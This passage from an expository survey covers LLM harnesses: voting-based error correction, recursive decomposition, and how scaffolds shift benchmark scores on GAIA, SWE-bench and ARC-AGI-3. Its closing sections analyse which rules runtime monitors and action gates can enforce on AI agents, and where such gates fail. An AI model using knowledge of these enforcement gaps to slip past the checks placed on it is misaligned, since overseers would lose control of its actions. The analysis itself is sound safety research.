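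The result reveals little about language models in particular, because one of its corollaries is that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine with the same kind of loop. A 4-gram model is a lookup table that chooses each token from the three tokens before it, and nobody would expect one to reason. Very simple parts become universal when they have unlimited memory and the right program. Neither proof establishes whether a model could write that program, or whether it would finish a useful computation in a reasonable time.

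### A million moves without an error

Both universality proofs depend on perfect execution. Schuurmans and colleagues could check for this because there were few possible prompts. Most tasks have an enormous number of possible prompts, and the model sometimes makes mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a harness designed to correct these mistakes before they spread.

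They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier work had found that reasoning models that write out the whole solution reliably solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

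Small error rates compound over many moves. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, its chance of getting all 1,048,575 right is about 1 in 10^4,577. Generating many complete solutions and selecting the best can't help when correct ones are this rare.

MAKER decides each move separately. Each call gives the model the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the strategy is to move that disk to the next peg in a fixed circular order. Otherwise, it is to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With two disks, this moves the small disk to the second peg, the large disk to the third, and then the small disk onto the large one. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the controller passes to the following call.

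For each move, the controller collects answers from separate calls until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose that each vote is correct with probability p and that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. For every series of votes in which the right answer wins by k, there is a mirror-image series in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first contains k more right votes than wrong ones and the second contains k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

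1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To succeed on a task of s moves, the system has to win s such votes:

P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For p = 0.99 and the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Required lead k | Chance that a wrong move wins the vote | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
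| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. The number of calls grows much more slowly, because reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average. Raising the lead from three to four increases the calls per move from about 3.1 to 4.1, so a third more computation raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. The lead needed for a fixed chance of success grows only as the logarithm of the number of moves.

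The method depends on voting after every move. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right at p = 0.99, and the controller would take a very long time to collect two matching correct answers.

It also depends on p being above one half. If the model gets a particular move right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct decision to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further. One such move is enough to ruin the whole run, however reliable the model is on the others.

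Repeated mistakes on the same move are therefore more dangerous than a slightly higher error rate. Meyerson and colleagues try to prevent them by discarding suspicious replies instead of repairing them. The controller rejects any reply that is in the wrong format, exceeds 750 tokens, or gives a position in which the 20 disks don't each appear exactly once. Long replies often contained confused, circular reasoning. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for most replies, but about 1 in 10 for those longer than about 700 tokens.

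The full run used GPT-4.1-mini, an inexpensive model without special training for reasoning, and a lead of three. With that lead and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Errors were still not fully independent, because more moves had two wrong answers in the first two votes than chance would predict. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of these moves. One move needed 18 votes before the correct answer was three ahead, and Meyerson and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difficulty.

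People supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to separate carrying out a plan from finding one, and they mention that models often suggest this same strategy when nobody provides it. Within those limits the result is strong, because the controller got a model that would normally fail within about a thousand moves to carry out a million in a row. The model could already make each move, so the controller added reliability over a length that the model could not manage alone.

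In a smaller experiment, the models also had to divide up the work. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, GPT-4.1-mini in this harness solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication has a well-known decomposition, so this is only a first step towards tasks where nobody knows a good one.

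Meyerson and colleagues suggest that such systems could also be safer, because each call receives little information and has little influence. That would make it harder for a model to carry out a plan of its own over many steps. But a model given only one small step also cannot detect when the steps add up to something harmful.

### Models that write their own decomposition

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave the decomposition to the model. Their harness is for inputs that are too long for the model's context window, or that fit but are read badly. It stores the input as a variable in a Python environment and at first shows the model only a description of it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on as many pieces as necessary. The code saves the results in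 further variables, and only a short excerpt of anything it prints goes back into the model's context window.

In the earlier example of 10,000 letters, the model itself could write the loop that counts the refund requests, without reading the letters or writing 10,000 instructions. The final answer can also be a stored variable, so it can be longer than any single reply the model could write.

The *recursion depth* is the number of levels of calls below the first model. At depth 0, the first model can run code on the text but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary language models. At greater depths, the models it calls can have a programming environment and make their own calls. Zhang and colleagues tested depths from 0 to 3, with GPT-5 as the first model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls below it.

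The table shows scores out of 100 on four tasks. CodeQA has questions about collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread across several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires the system to classify nearly every line of a long list and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries.

| System | CodeQA (up to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
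|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with repeated summaries | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the text in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 66 | 92 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents are far longer than its context window of 272,000 tokens. The recursive harness improved on this mostly by keeping the text outside the window and searching it with code. It scored 88 without calling any other model. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that can also open the text as a file, scored slightly higher than every version of the harness.

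Calls to other models matter more when the system has to understand every part of the input. On OOLONG, the version without these calls did worse than GPT-5 alone, while the depth 1 version did better by 12 points. OOLONG-Pairs inputs fit easily into GPT-5's window, but GPT-5 gets almost nothing right. A list of 1,000 entries contains about 500,000 pairs, which is too many for a model to compare one by one in a reply of ordinary length, but a loop can go through them all.

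How the model makes its calls also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared their harness with an agent that could run code and call other models but had the whole input in its context window. That agent scored 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs and zero on BrowseComp-Plus. The same kinds of tools were not enough without a way to handle the text from outside the context window.

The evidence on deeper recursion is mixed. With GPT-5, going from depth 1 to depth 3 raised the score on OOLONG-Pairs by 18 points, but that test has only 20 questions. The two-point gain on OOLONG is one task out of 50, and on CodeQA, depth 3 was worse than depth 2. With Qwen3-Coder, even the first level of calls lowered the CodeQA score from 66 to 56. Researchers who reproduced the method in 2026 found deeper recursion harmful. A plausible reason is that each level gives the model another chance to divide the task badly or write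 faulty code. Breadth-first search and MAKER don't have this problem, because a person fixed the decomposition in advance.

A model therefore needs some skill to benefit from this harness. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did poorly in it at first. Zhang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 recorded runs of a much larger model using the same harness on tasks from unrelated areas. Its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%. It learned to write better programs for the harness and still used it after training, unlike the students that Gai and colleagues trained to work alone.

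## How much controllers change the measured performance of models

Every agent needs a harness, so the practical question for builders is usually which one to use. Several studies from 2026 keep the model fixed and change the harness. They report differences from almost nothing to more than 50 points out of 100, though working out what those points measure takes some care.

### Five models in three scaffolds

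Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered such a comparison, which means fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds:

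- In *ReAct*, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it gives an answer.
- In *Planner-Actor-Rater*, the same model has three roles. The planner divides up the task, the actor carries out the parts with tools, and the rater reviews progress and can ask for revisions.
- In *planner-then-executor*, the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

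The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A software fault stopped many runs of the Claude models, so their gaps depend on how one counts those runs.

| Model | Level 1, stopped runs left out | Level 2, stopped runs counted as wrong | Level 2, stopped runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
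| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is 28 points. Opus answered 84% of the Level 2 questions correctly in Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% in ReAct. But the fault stopped about a fifth of Opus's Level 2 runs in the two planning scaffolds. It occurred when the model fetched web pages, so leaving those runs out may remove some of the harder questions from these scaffolds' scores but not from ReAct's. The real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

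The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so only a comparison between those two isolates the effect of the loop's structure. The same loop can help one model and harm another. Gemini scored 86% on Level 2 with planner-then-executor and 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater. On Level 1, Haiku got only 23% right with planner-then-executor, which was clearly its worst scaffold.

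Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on Level 1 but not on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap between its best and worst scores once the stopped runs were excluded. Even the Level 1 result is weaker than it looks, because a gap can come from a scaffold either helping or hurting a model. Haiku's 25-point gap is mostly due to one scaffold that lowered its score. Because the gap can't be negative, chance alone produces a gap of a few points, which may fully explain GPT-5.5's small gaps.

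Extra computation doesn't explain the success of the planning scaffolds. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor, and it also produced the most output tokens. Gemini in planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination on Level 2 and the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer. However, all the models ran with their built-in reasoning modes off. A written plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller with those modes on.

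### Why gains shrink on some tasks and grow on others

Starace's prediction is more accurate for software repair. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on SWE-bench Verified for three elaborate harnesses with those for mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line. The table shows the gain over mini-SWE-agent in percentage points. The figure in brackets, calculated from the paper's numbers, is the gain as a share of the issues that mini-SWE-agent left unsolved.

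| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (score) | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| SWE-agent | +9.6 (20%) | +4.1 (12%) | – |
| OpenHands | +13.6 (29%) | +5.5 (16%) | – |
| Tools | +10.4 (22%) | +7.5 (21%) | +5.6 (17%) |

Part of the decline occurs because a stronger model leaves fewer issues for a harness to help solve. The shares in brackets correct for this. They still fall sharply for SWE-agent and OpenHands, but the share for Tools hardly changes between the two Sonnet models.

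Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment with ten open models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, again without reasoning modes. They compared mini-SWE-agent with the full coding agent OpenCode on 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro, another set of software repairs. OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points (18 issues) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points (8 issues) with the strongest. With so few issues, some of the narrowing could be chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode made little difference to the weakest, helped those in the middle, and solved only about two more issues than mini-SWE-agent with the strongest.

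The strongest models benefited much more on a harder benchmark, ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a whole program from scratch, with a working copy of the original to experiment on. OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. On SWE-bench Pro, the same change of harness had raised their scores by 2.7 and 0.6 points, respectively. Weaker models didn't benefit consistently from OpenCode on ProgramBench.

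A small calculation shows how both patterns can occur. Suppose a model solves a share a of the tasks in a simple harness, and an elaborate harness lets it solve a share r of the rest. The gain is (1 − a) × r. A weak model with a = 10% and r = 5% gains 4.5 points. A middling model with a = 50% and r = 30% gains 15. A strong model with a = 90% and r = 50% gains only 5, even though it uses the harness best. On a harder set of tasks, the strong model's figures might drop to 50% and 30%, and it would then gain 15 points while the weak model gained nothing.

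So harness gains can shrink on a fixed set of tasks as models improve without shrinking on the tasks people give to the newest models. This fits Opus's results on GAIA, where the gap was 3 points on Level 1 and at least 14 on Level 2. Hu and colleagues add another possible reason for the decline on software repair. Developers may have trained recent models on this kind of task, so the models have already learned the workflow a harness would impose.

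### Which parts of a harness carry the gain

Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out where the improvement on ProgramBench came from. Dedicated tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files raised the scores of Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.6 and 3.5 points. The largest gains, 5.9 and 4.5 points, came from subagents, which are separate calls with a fresh context. These subagents studied the original program, compared the new one with it, and reviewed the result. Subagents for general stages of software development, such as requirements analysis and architecture, lowered the scores. The useful subagents therefore contained knowledge about this kind of task.

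Explicit to-do lists helped only slightly. Compressing the history cut prompt tokens by more than half but lowered performance by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details that the model needed later. All the components together raised performance by 7.4 and 6.2 points.

The full version also changed how the models explored. In one task, an agent in the simple harness tried the original program 133 times and produced a copy that passed 25% of the tests. In the full version, the agent tried it 43 times and its copy passed 68%. In another task, the agent made 3 trials in the simple harness and 45 in the full version, and the pass rate rose from 62% to 75%.

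*Harness Engineering* describes a related ablation by Lin and colleagues, whose system automatically improves a harness that starts with only a command line. The improved harness scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The improvement came from tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), not from changes to the system prompt alone. This is compatible with compression hurting performance, since long-term memory stores information and compression discards some of it.

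Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, tested more directly whether instructions to the model can replace a program. Their harness is for small open models, which often report that they have finished when the requested file doesn't exist. When a model reports this, the harness checks the working directory and keeps the run going if something is missing. On 18 tasks not used in the design, the full set of these checks raised the score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Telling the model in the task text to make the same checks did not close the gap.

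Comparisons of whole harnesses show larger but less informative differences. Across four open models and 18 tasks, Wang and Huang's harness averaged 0.886, while three existing ones averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With the smallest model, gemma4:e2b, their harness scored 0.821 and the best competitor 0.271. In the other harnesses, this model stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although it had at least ninety minutes. But the competitors were built around large cloud models and Unix-style systems, and Wang and Huang ran them with small models on Windows, so some of the difference comes from how poorly the competitors suited the test setup.

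### Harnesses written by other models

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write harnesses to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions from four benchmarks on what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder model received 195 questions with their answers, could write any program, and could test it on those questions before submitting it. Qian and colleagues then ran each finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions.

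GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 with a plain prompt. Its mean across 57 harnesses was 0.763, a gain of 0.275, and every harness beat the plain prompt. The best of the 57 reached 0.912, compared with 0.619 for the larger GPT-5.4 without a harness. A harness designed by people scored higher, at 0.939.

Many of the harnesses answered questions with ordinary code, without calling GPT-5.4-mini, so their scores don't show that the model had these abilities all along. In one harness, written by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered practically all the questions and the score was 0.879. The result would have been about the same with any other model, or none. On BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, one can often tell from the question whether a character saw something change, and a simple rule then gives the answer. The builder had found this rule and put it into the program.

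GPT-5.4-mini also wrote harnesses for itself, which raised its average to 0.706 on one coding platform and 0.656 on another. It gained roughly 0.2 without a stronger model, although it got some information from the labelled examples. Harnesses written by GPT-5.5 averaged 0.875, and the difference is a fair estimate of how much the stronger builder added.

Five of the builders achieved a mean gain of 0.110 with a stronger target, Gemini-3.5-flash, compared with 0.262 with GPT-5.4-mini. The gains are much closer as a share of the errors in the plain setup, at 46% and 51%. But almost all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, where both models had scored about 0.5 on two-choice questions, no better than guessing. In 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, Gemini scored lower with the harness. Qian and colleagues suggest that extra prompts and rules disrupt answers a strong model would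 otherwise get right.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A recent comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games, has caused much confusion. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1% for that level. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%.

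The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built a system around it. A test with Duke University supports this choice. Claude Opus 4.6, running in a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The dispute began in July, when ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave that model an official score of 30.16%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the model with two features of the company's own programming interface. One retains the reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction,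 summarises old material when the conversation becomes long instead of cutting it off. With these features on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness. ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

In September, ARC Prize published scores for OpenAI's next model under both conditions in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward, and the Provider Adapter harness adds retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the score and the cost of the run, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, at each level of reasoning effort.

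| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

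The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each column, at different effort settings. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter added between 36 and 81 points. The technology site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, probably because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the same things again.

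Neither feature of the Provider Adapter contains information about the games. The first retains the model's own reasoning, which the plain sampling loop would have kept in the context window anyway, so that part of the gain is elicitation, or more exactly the removal of a handicap. The second, compaction, does more because it lets a system keep working after its history has outgrown the window. ARC Prize turned on both features together, so nobody can tell from these scores how much each contributed.

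On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. News reports often compare Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, and TNW acknowledges having done so. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses, and says that Astra's high score does not make it an artificial general intelligence.

It also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for navigation, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize regards such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Separately, Strands Agents, which makes a general-purpose harness, reports a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize had measured at 30.16%. If an independent test confirms this, harnesses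 will explain most of the difference between the July and September headline results.

### What these comparisons confound

A higher score in a new harness can come from extra computation, knowledge written into the program, a better fit with one model, or information about the test. The studies vary widely in how much they control for these factors.

Computation is the easiest to measure, and in the GAIA and ARC-AGI-3 results, the better harness often used less of it. But Hu and colleagues' full harness used 16% more prompt tokens and 38% more output tokens with Qwen3.7-Max, so some of its gain could come from the larger budget. The right comparison gives the simple harness the same budget, for instance by letting it make more attempts and choosing among them without using the answer key.

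The fit between a harness and a model is harder to control, because engineers improve a harness by watching one model fail in it. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others, and treats its results as lower bounds. In a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, also cited by Starace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. Differences this large can change how models rank. Wang and Huang cite a study of 66 combinations of model and harness in which the rankings reversed, but a study by Ndzomga, cited by Starace, found stable rankings across 33 scaffolds. Whether rankings hold when the harness changes may depend on which harnesses and models are compared.

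Some measurements are less sensitive to the controller. Gringras tested six frontier models in four configurations on safety benchmarks and, according to Starace, found only small effects when the evaluation format stayed the same.

The Duke experiment shows how information about the test can affect scores. Qian and colleagues guarded against memorised answers by testing on many questions the builders had not seen, and scores on the 195 examples closely predicted the full results. But the new questions came from the same four benchmarks, so a rule that relies on the wording of BigToM's questions would pass this test and could still fail on other stories about mistaken beliefs.

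No one experiment distinguishes elicitation from extension, but several of these answer part of the question. Wang and Huang's control, which puts the harness's instruction into the prompt, tests whether the model only needed that instruction. A harness written by the model itself, without labelled answers, would contain no knowledge from a stronger builder. Counting the answers that code produces without the model shows how much the program does alone. Testing a harness on unfamiliar tasks shows whether it contains a general method or a solution to the benchmark. Gai and colleagues add two more tests, replacing the model with a lookup table and distilling the harness into a network of the same size. None of the benchmark comparisons combines all these tests with an equal budget.

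### Whether better models make harnesses unnecessary

The best argument against elaborate harnesses is that they mostly correct the weaknesses of particular models. Someone notices that a model forgets its plan or stops too early, and writes a program to prevent it. Developers then train the next model on long tasks, the weakness disappears, and the program either repeats what the model already does or interferes with it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an external technique, has already become part of how models are trained, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects the same to happen to the best ideas from harnesses.

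There is good evidence for this view. The gains on software repair have shrunk, and Gemini-3.5-flash often did worse with rules written to help it. *Harness Engineering* notes that mini-SWE-agent reports scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size, although the developers measured these scores themselves, with different models and at different times. On ARC-AGI-3, official scores under provider-neutral conditions rose from below 1% in March to 62.7% in September without any custom strategy. Astra also invented a compact notation for tracking the games and, when it could run code, wrote the kind of solver a person would once have put into the harness.

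The evidence against it comes from the same strong models. On ProgramBench, only the newest models could consistently use a complex harness. Astra, the strongest model in any of these comparisons, had a best score 37 points higher with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter than with its other harness. But the Provider Adapter gives the model a better memory without any advice on how to play, which is what someone who expects harnesses to become simpler would recommend.

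The argument is therefore most convincing for the parts of a harness that tell a model how to work, at least on tasks the model already does well. It is much weaker for memory, tools and access to the outside world. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. They conclude that this changes how work is divided between the model and the harness but does not eliminate the harness. Some program still has to run the model's commands, and that program also determines which ones to block.

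## Which rules about a sequence of actions a gate can enforce

The program that runs a model's commands can refuse any one of them. But many rules concern the order, number or timing of actions, and some of these rules are impossible for any gate to enforce, even one that never misjudges a single action.

### Rules as sets of traces

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user. A *trace* is the sequence of actions in one run, finite or infinite, and a *policy* is the set of traces that a rule permits. Two of the paper's rules are a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

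Suppose the cap is $500, and the assistant transfers $300, $150 and $100 to the same person in one day. The third transfer brings the total to $550, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A *bad prefix* is a finite trace that violates the rule however it continues. A policy is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix. The ban on sending is also a safety property, because the trace up to and including any email sent after the revocation is a bad prefix.

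The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" has no bad prefixes. A trace breaks it only if a confirmation never comes, and a payment still unconfirmed after a week may be confirmed tomorrow. Such a rule is a *liveness property*, a policy that every finite trace can still satisfy if it continues in the right way.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave these definitions in the 1980s and proved that every policy combines a safety property and a liveness property. "Safety" here refers to a rule's logical form, not to how much harm it prevents, so a rule that all emails must use blue type is a safety property, but a rule that the alarm must eventually ring after a fire is not.

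Infinite traces are an idealisation because real runs always end, but the conclusion about the payment rule also holds for finite runs. A run that stops right after a payment breaks the rule, but it would have satisfied the rule if a confirmation had followed, so the payment alone is still not a bad prefix.

### Monitors that know only the past

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He derives what they can enforce from three facts about them:

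- A monitor has only the current run to go on, so the rule must classify each trace by itself.
- It doesn't know what the program will do next. The program might stop after any step, so if the trace up to that point would count as a violation, the monitor has to prevent the step, even if a later action would have put things right.
- It can reject a run only after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so these monitors can enforce nothing else.

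Schneider describes such monitors as *security automata*. An automaton has a set of states, and each state lists the permitted actions and the states they lead to. The ban on sending needs two states. In the first, every action is permitted, and a revocation leads to the second, where sending is not. The cap needs more states because the automaton has to keep a running total. Several automata can run side by side and enforce all their rules together if the program stops whenever any of them rejects a step.

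The automaton only works if it receives every relevant action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to cover them all. The program must also be unable to tamper with the automaton.

In principle, then, a monitor can enforce rules that cover a whole run, however long. But in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) find that the guarantees of runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons, even though they call it the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents.

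### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can edit the sequence of actions as well as stop it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, which can suppress an action or insert one of their own. When the program tries to make a payment, the automaton can hold the payment and let the program continue as if the payment had gone through. If the program later confirms the payment, the automaton releases the payment and the confirmation together. Otherwise, the money never leaves the account. The automaton thus enforces the rule that every payment must later be confirmed, which is not a safety property.

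This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite trace obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. A compliant run therefore always reaches another point where everything so far obeys the rule and the automaton can release the actions it is holding. Database transactions follow the same pattern.

The payment rule is a renewal property if one confirmation settles all earlier payments, but not if each payment needs its own. Suppose the program makes payments 1 and 2, confirms 1, makes payment 3, confirms 2, makes payment 4, confirms 3, and so on. It eventually confirms every payment, but at least one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton never reaches a moment when it can release everything. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with resources that a program opens and closes. If the order of the payments doesn't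 matter, an automaton could release payment 1 with its confirmation and keep holding payment 2.

The gate needs the delay as well as the ability to edit. An earlier report, *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), considers automata that must pass on each action of a compliant run before the next one arrives. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, such an automaton can enforce only safety properties, even though it can insert and suppress actions. To guard against a run that stops after the payment, it would have to change something at that point, but this would also alter the compliant run in which a confirmation follows.

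A monitor can enforce more rules if other software limits what the program does. In one example, code added at each of a program's exits closes any open resources, so the monitor can safely let the program open them. A payment tool that always made and confirmed a payment in a single call would help an assistant's gate in the same way.

Delaying an action fails when the outside world has to respond to it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Similarly, a bank that confirms payments only after receiving the money will never confirm a payment that the automaton is holding. The automaton may also lack a password or secret key it needs to carry out an action itself.

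### Gates on irreversible actions

Ray therefore studies gates that must decide on each proposed action immediately and can't undo anything they have allowed. Such a gate bases its decision on the actions already carried out, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. The theorem assumes these answers are always right, even for questions of meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data (see the next section).

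The gate has to meet two requirements:

- *Soundness*: whatever the agent proposes, the actions carried out obey the policy.
- *Transparency*: if the proposed actions obey the policy, the gate lets each of them through unchanged.

By Ray's theorem, a gate can meet both requirements for a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute whether a finite trace contains a bad prefix. The theorem does not cover the policy that permits nothing.

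The first half of the proof constructs a gate that checks each action before it runs and blocks any that would complete a bad prefix. Every violation of a safety property contains a bad prefix, so the actions that get through can't violate it. A compliant agent never proposes a bad prefix, so the gate never interferes with it.

For the second half, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some trace x violates the policy but has no bad prefix, so every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of some permitted trace. If the agent proposes the actions of x one by one, the gate has the same information at each action as it would in a permitted trace that starts the same way. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action in the permitted trace, so it allows the action in x too. The gate therefore lets through all of x and is not sound.

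The gate must also be able to recognise bad prefixes, because enforcing the rule requires detecting them. Someone can check whether a finite trace contains a bad prefix by proposing the trace's actions to a working gate in order and seeing whether it blocks any.

Ray's written definition of soundness is too weak for this proof because it requires only that the actions carried out contain no bad prefix. The payment rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing it, and the theorem would be false. The proof works if soundness instead requires the actions carried out to obey the policy. This is the definition given above, and Ray's payment example relies on it.

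In that example, an agent proposes a payment. "Pay, then confirm" is a permitted trace, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. If the agent then stops without confirming, it has broken the rule and the payment has already been made. Ray shows that making random choices doesn't help the gate. Replacing actions doesn't let it enforce more policies either, but it can make the gate less disruptive, for instance by reducing a transfer to the amount left under the cap.

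The transparency requirement makes the payment rule unenforceable. Without it, a gate could guarantee that no payment goes unconfirmed by blocking every payment. Ligatti and colleagues observe in their 2003 report that an automaton can enforce almost any rule by ignoring its input and always producing the same harmless output, though often not in a useful way. The limits in this section therefore apply to enforcing a rule without also blocking compliant actions.

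### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the assistant knows whether the user's company is about to be sold, and its messages must not depend on this secret. Two assistants write to a colleague:

| | Company is for sale | Company is not for sale |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant | "Let's meet at 3." | "Let's meet at 3." |
| Second assistant | "Let's meet at 3." | "Let's meet at 4." |

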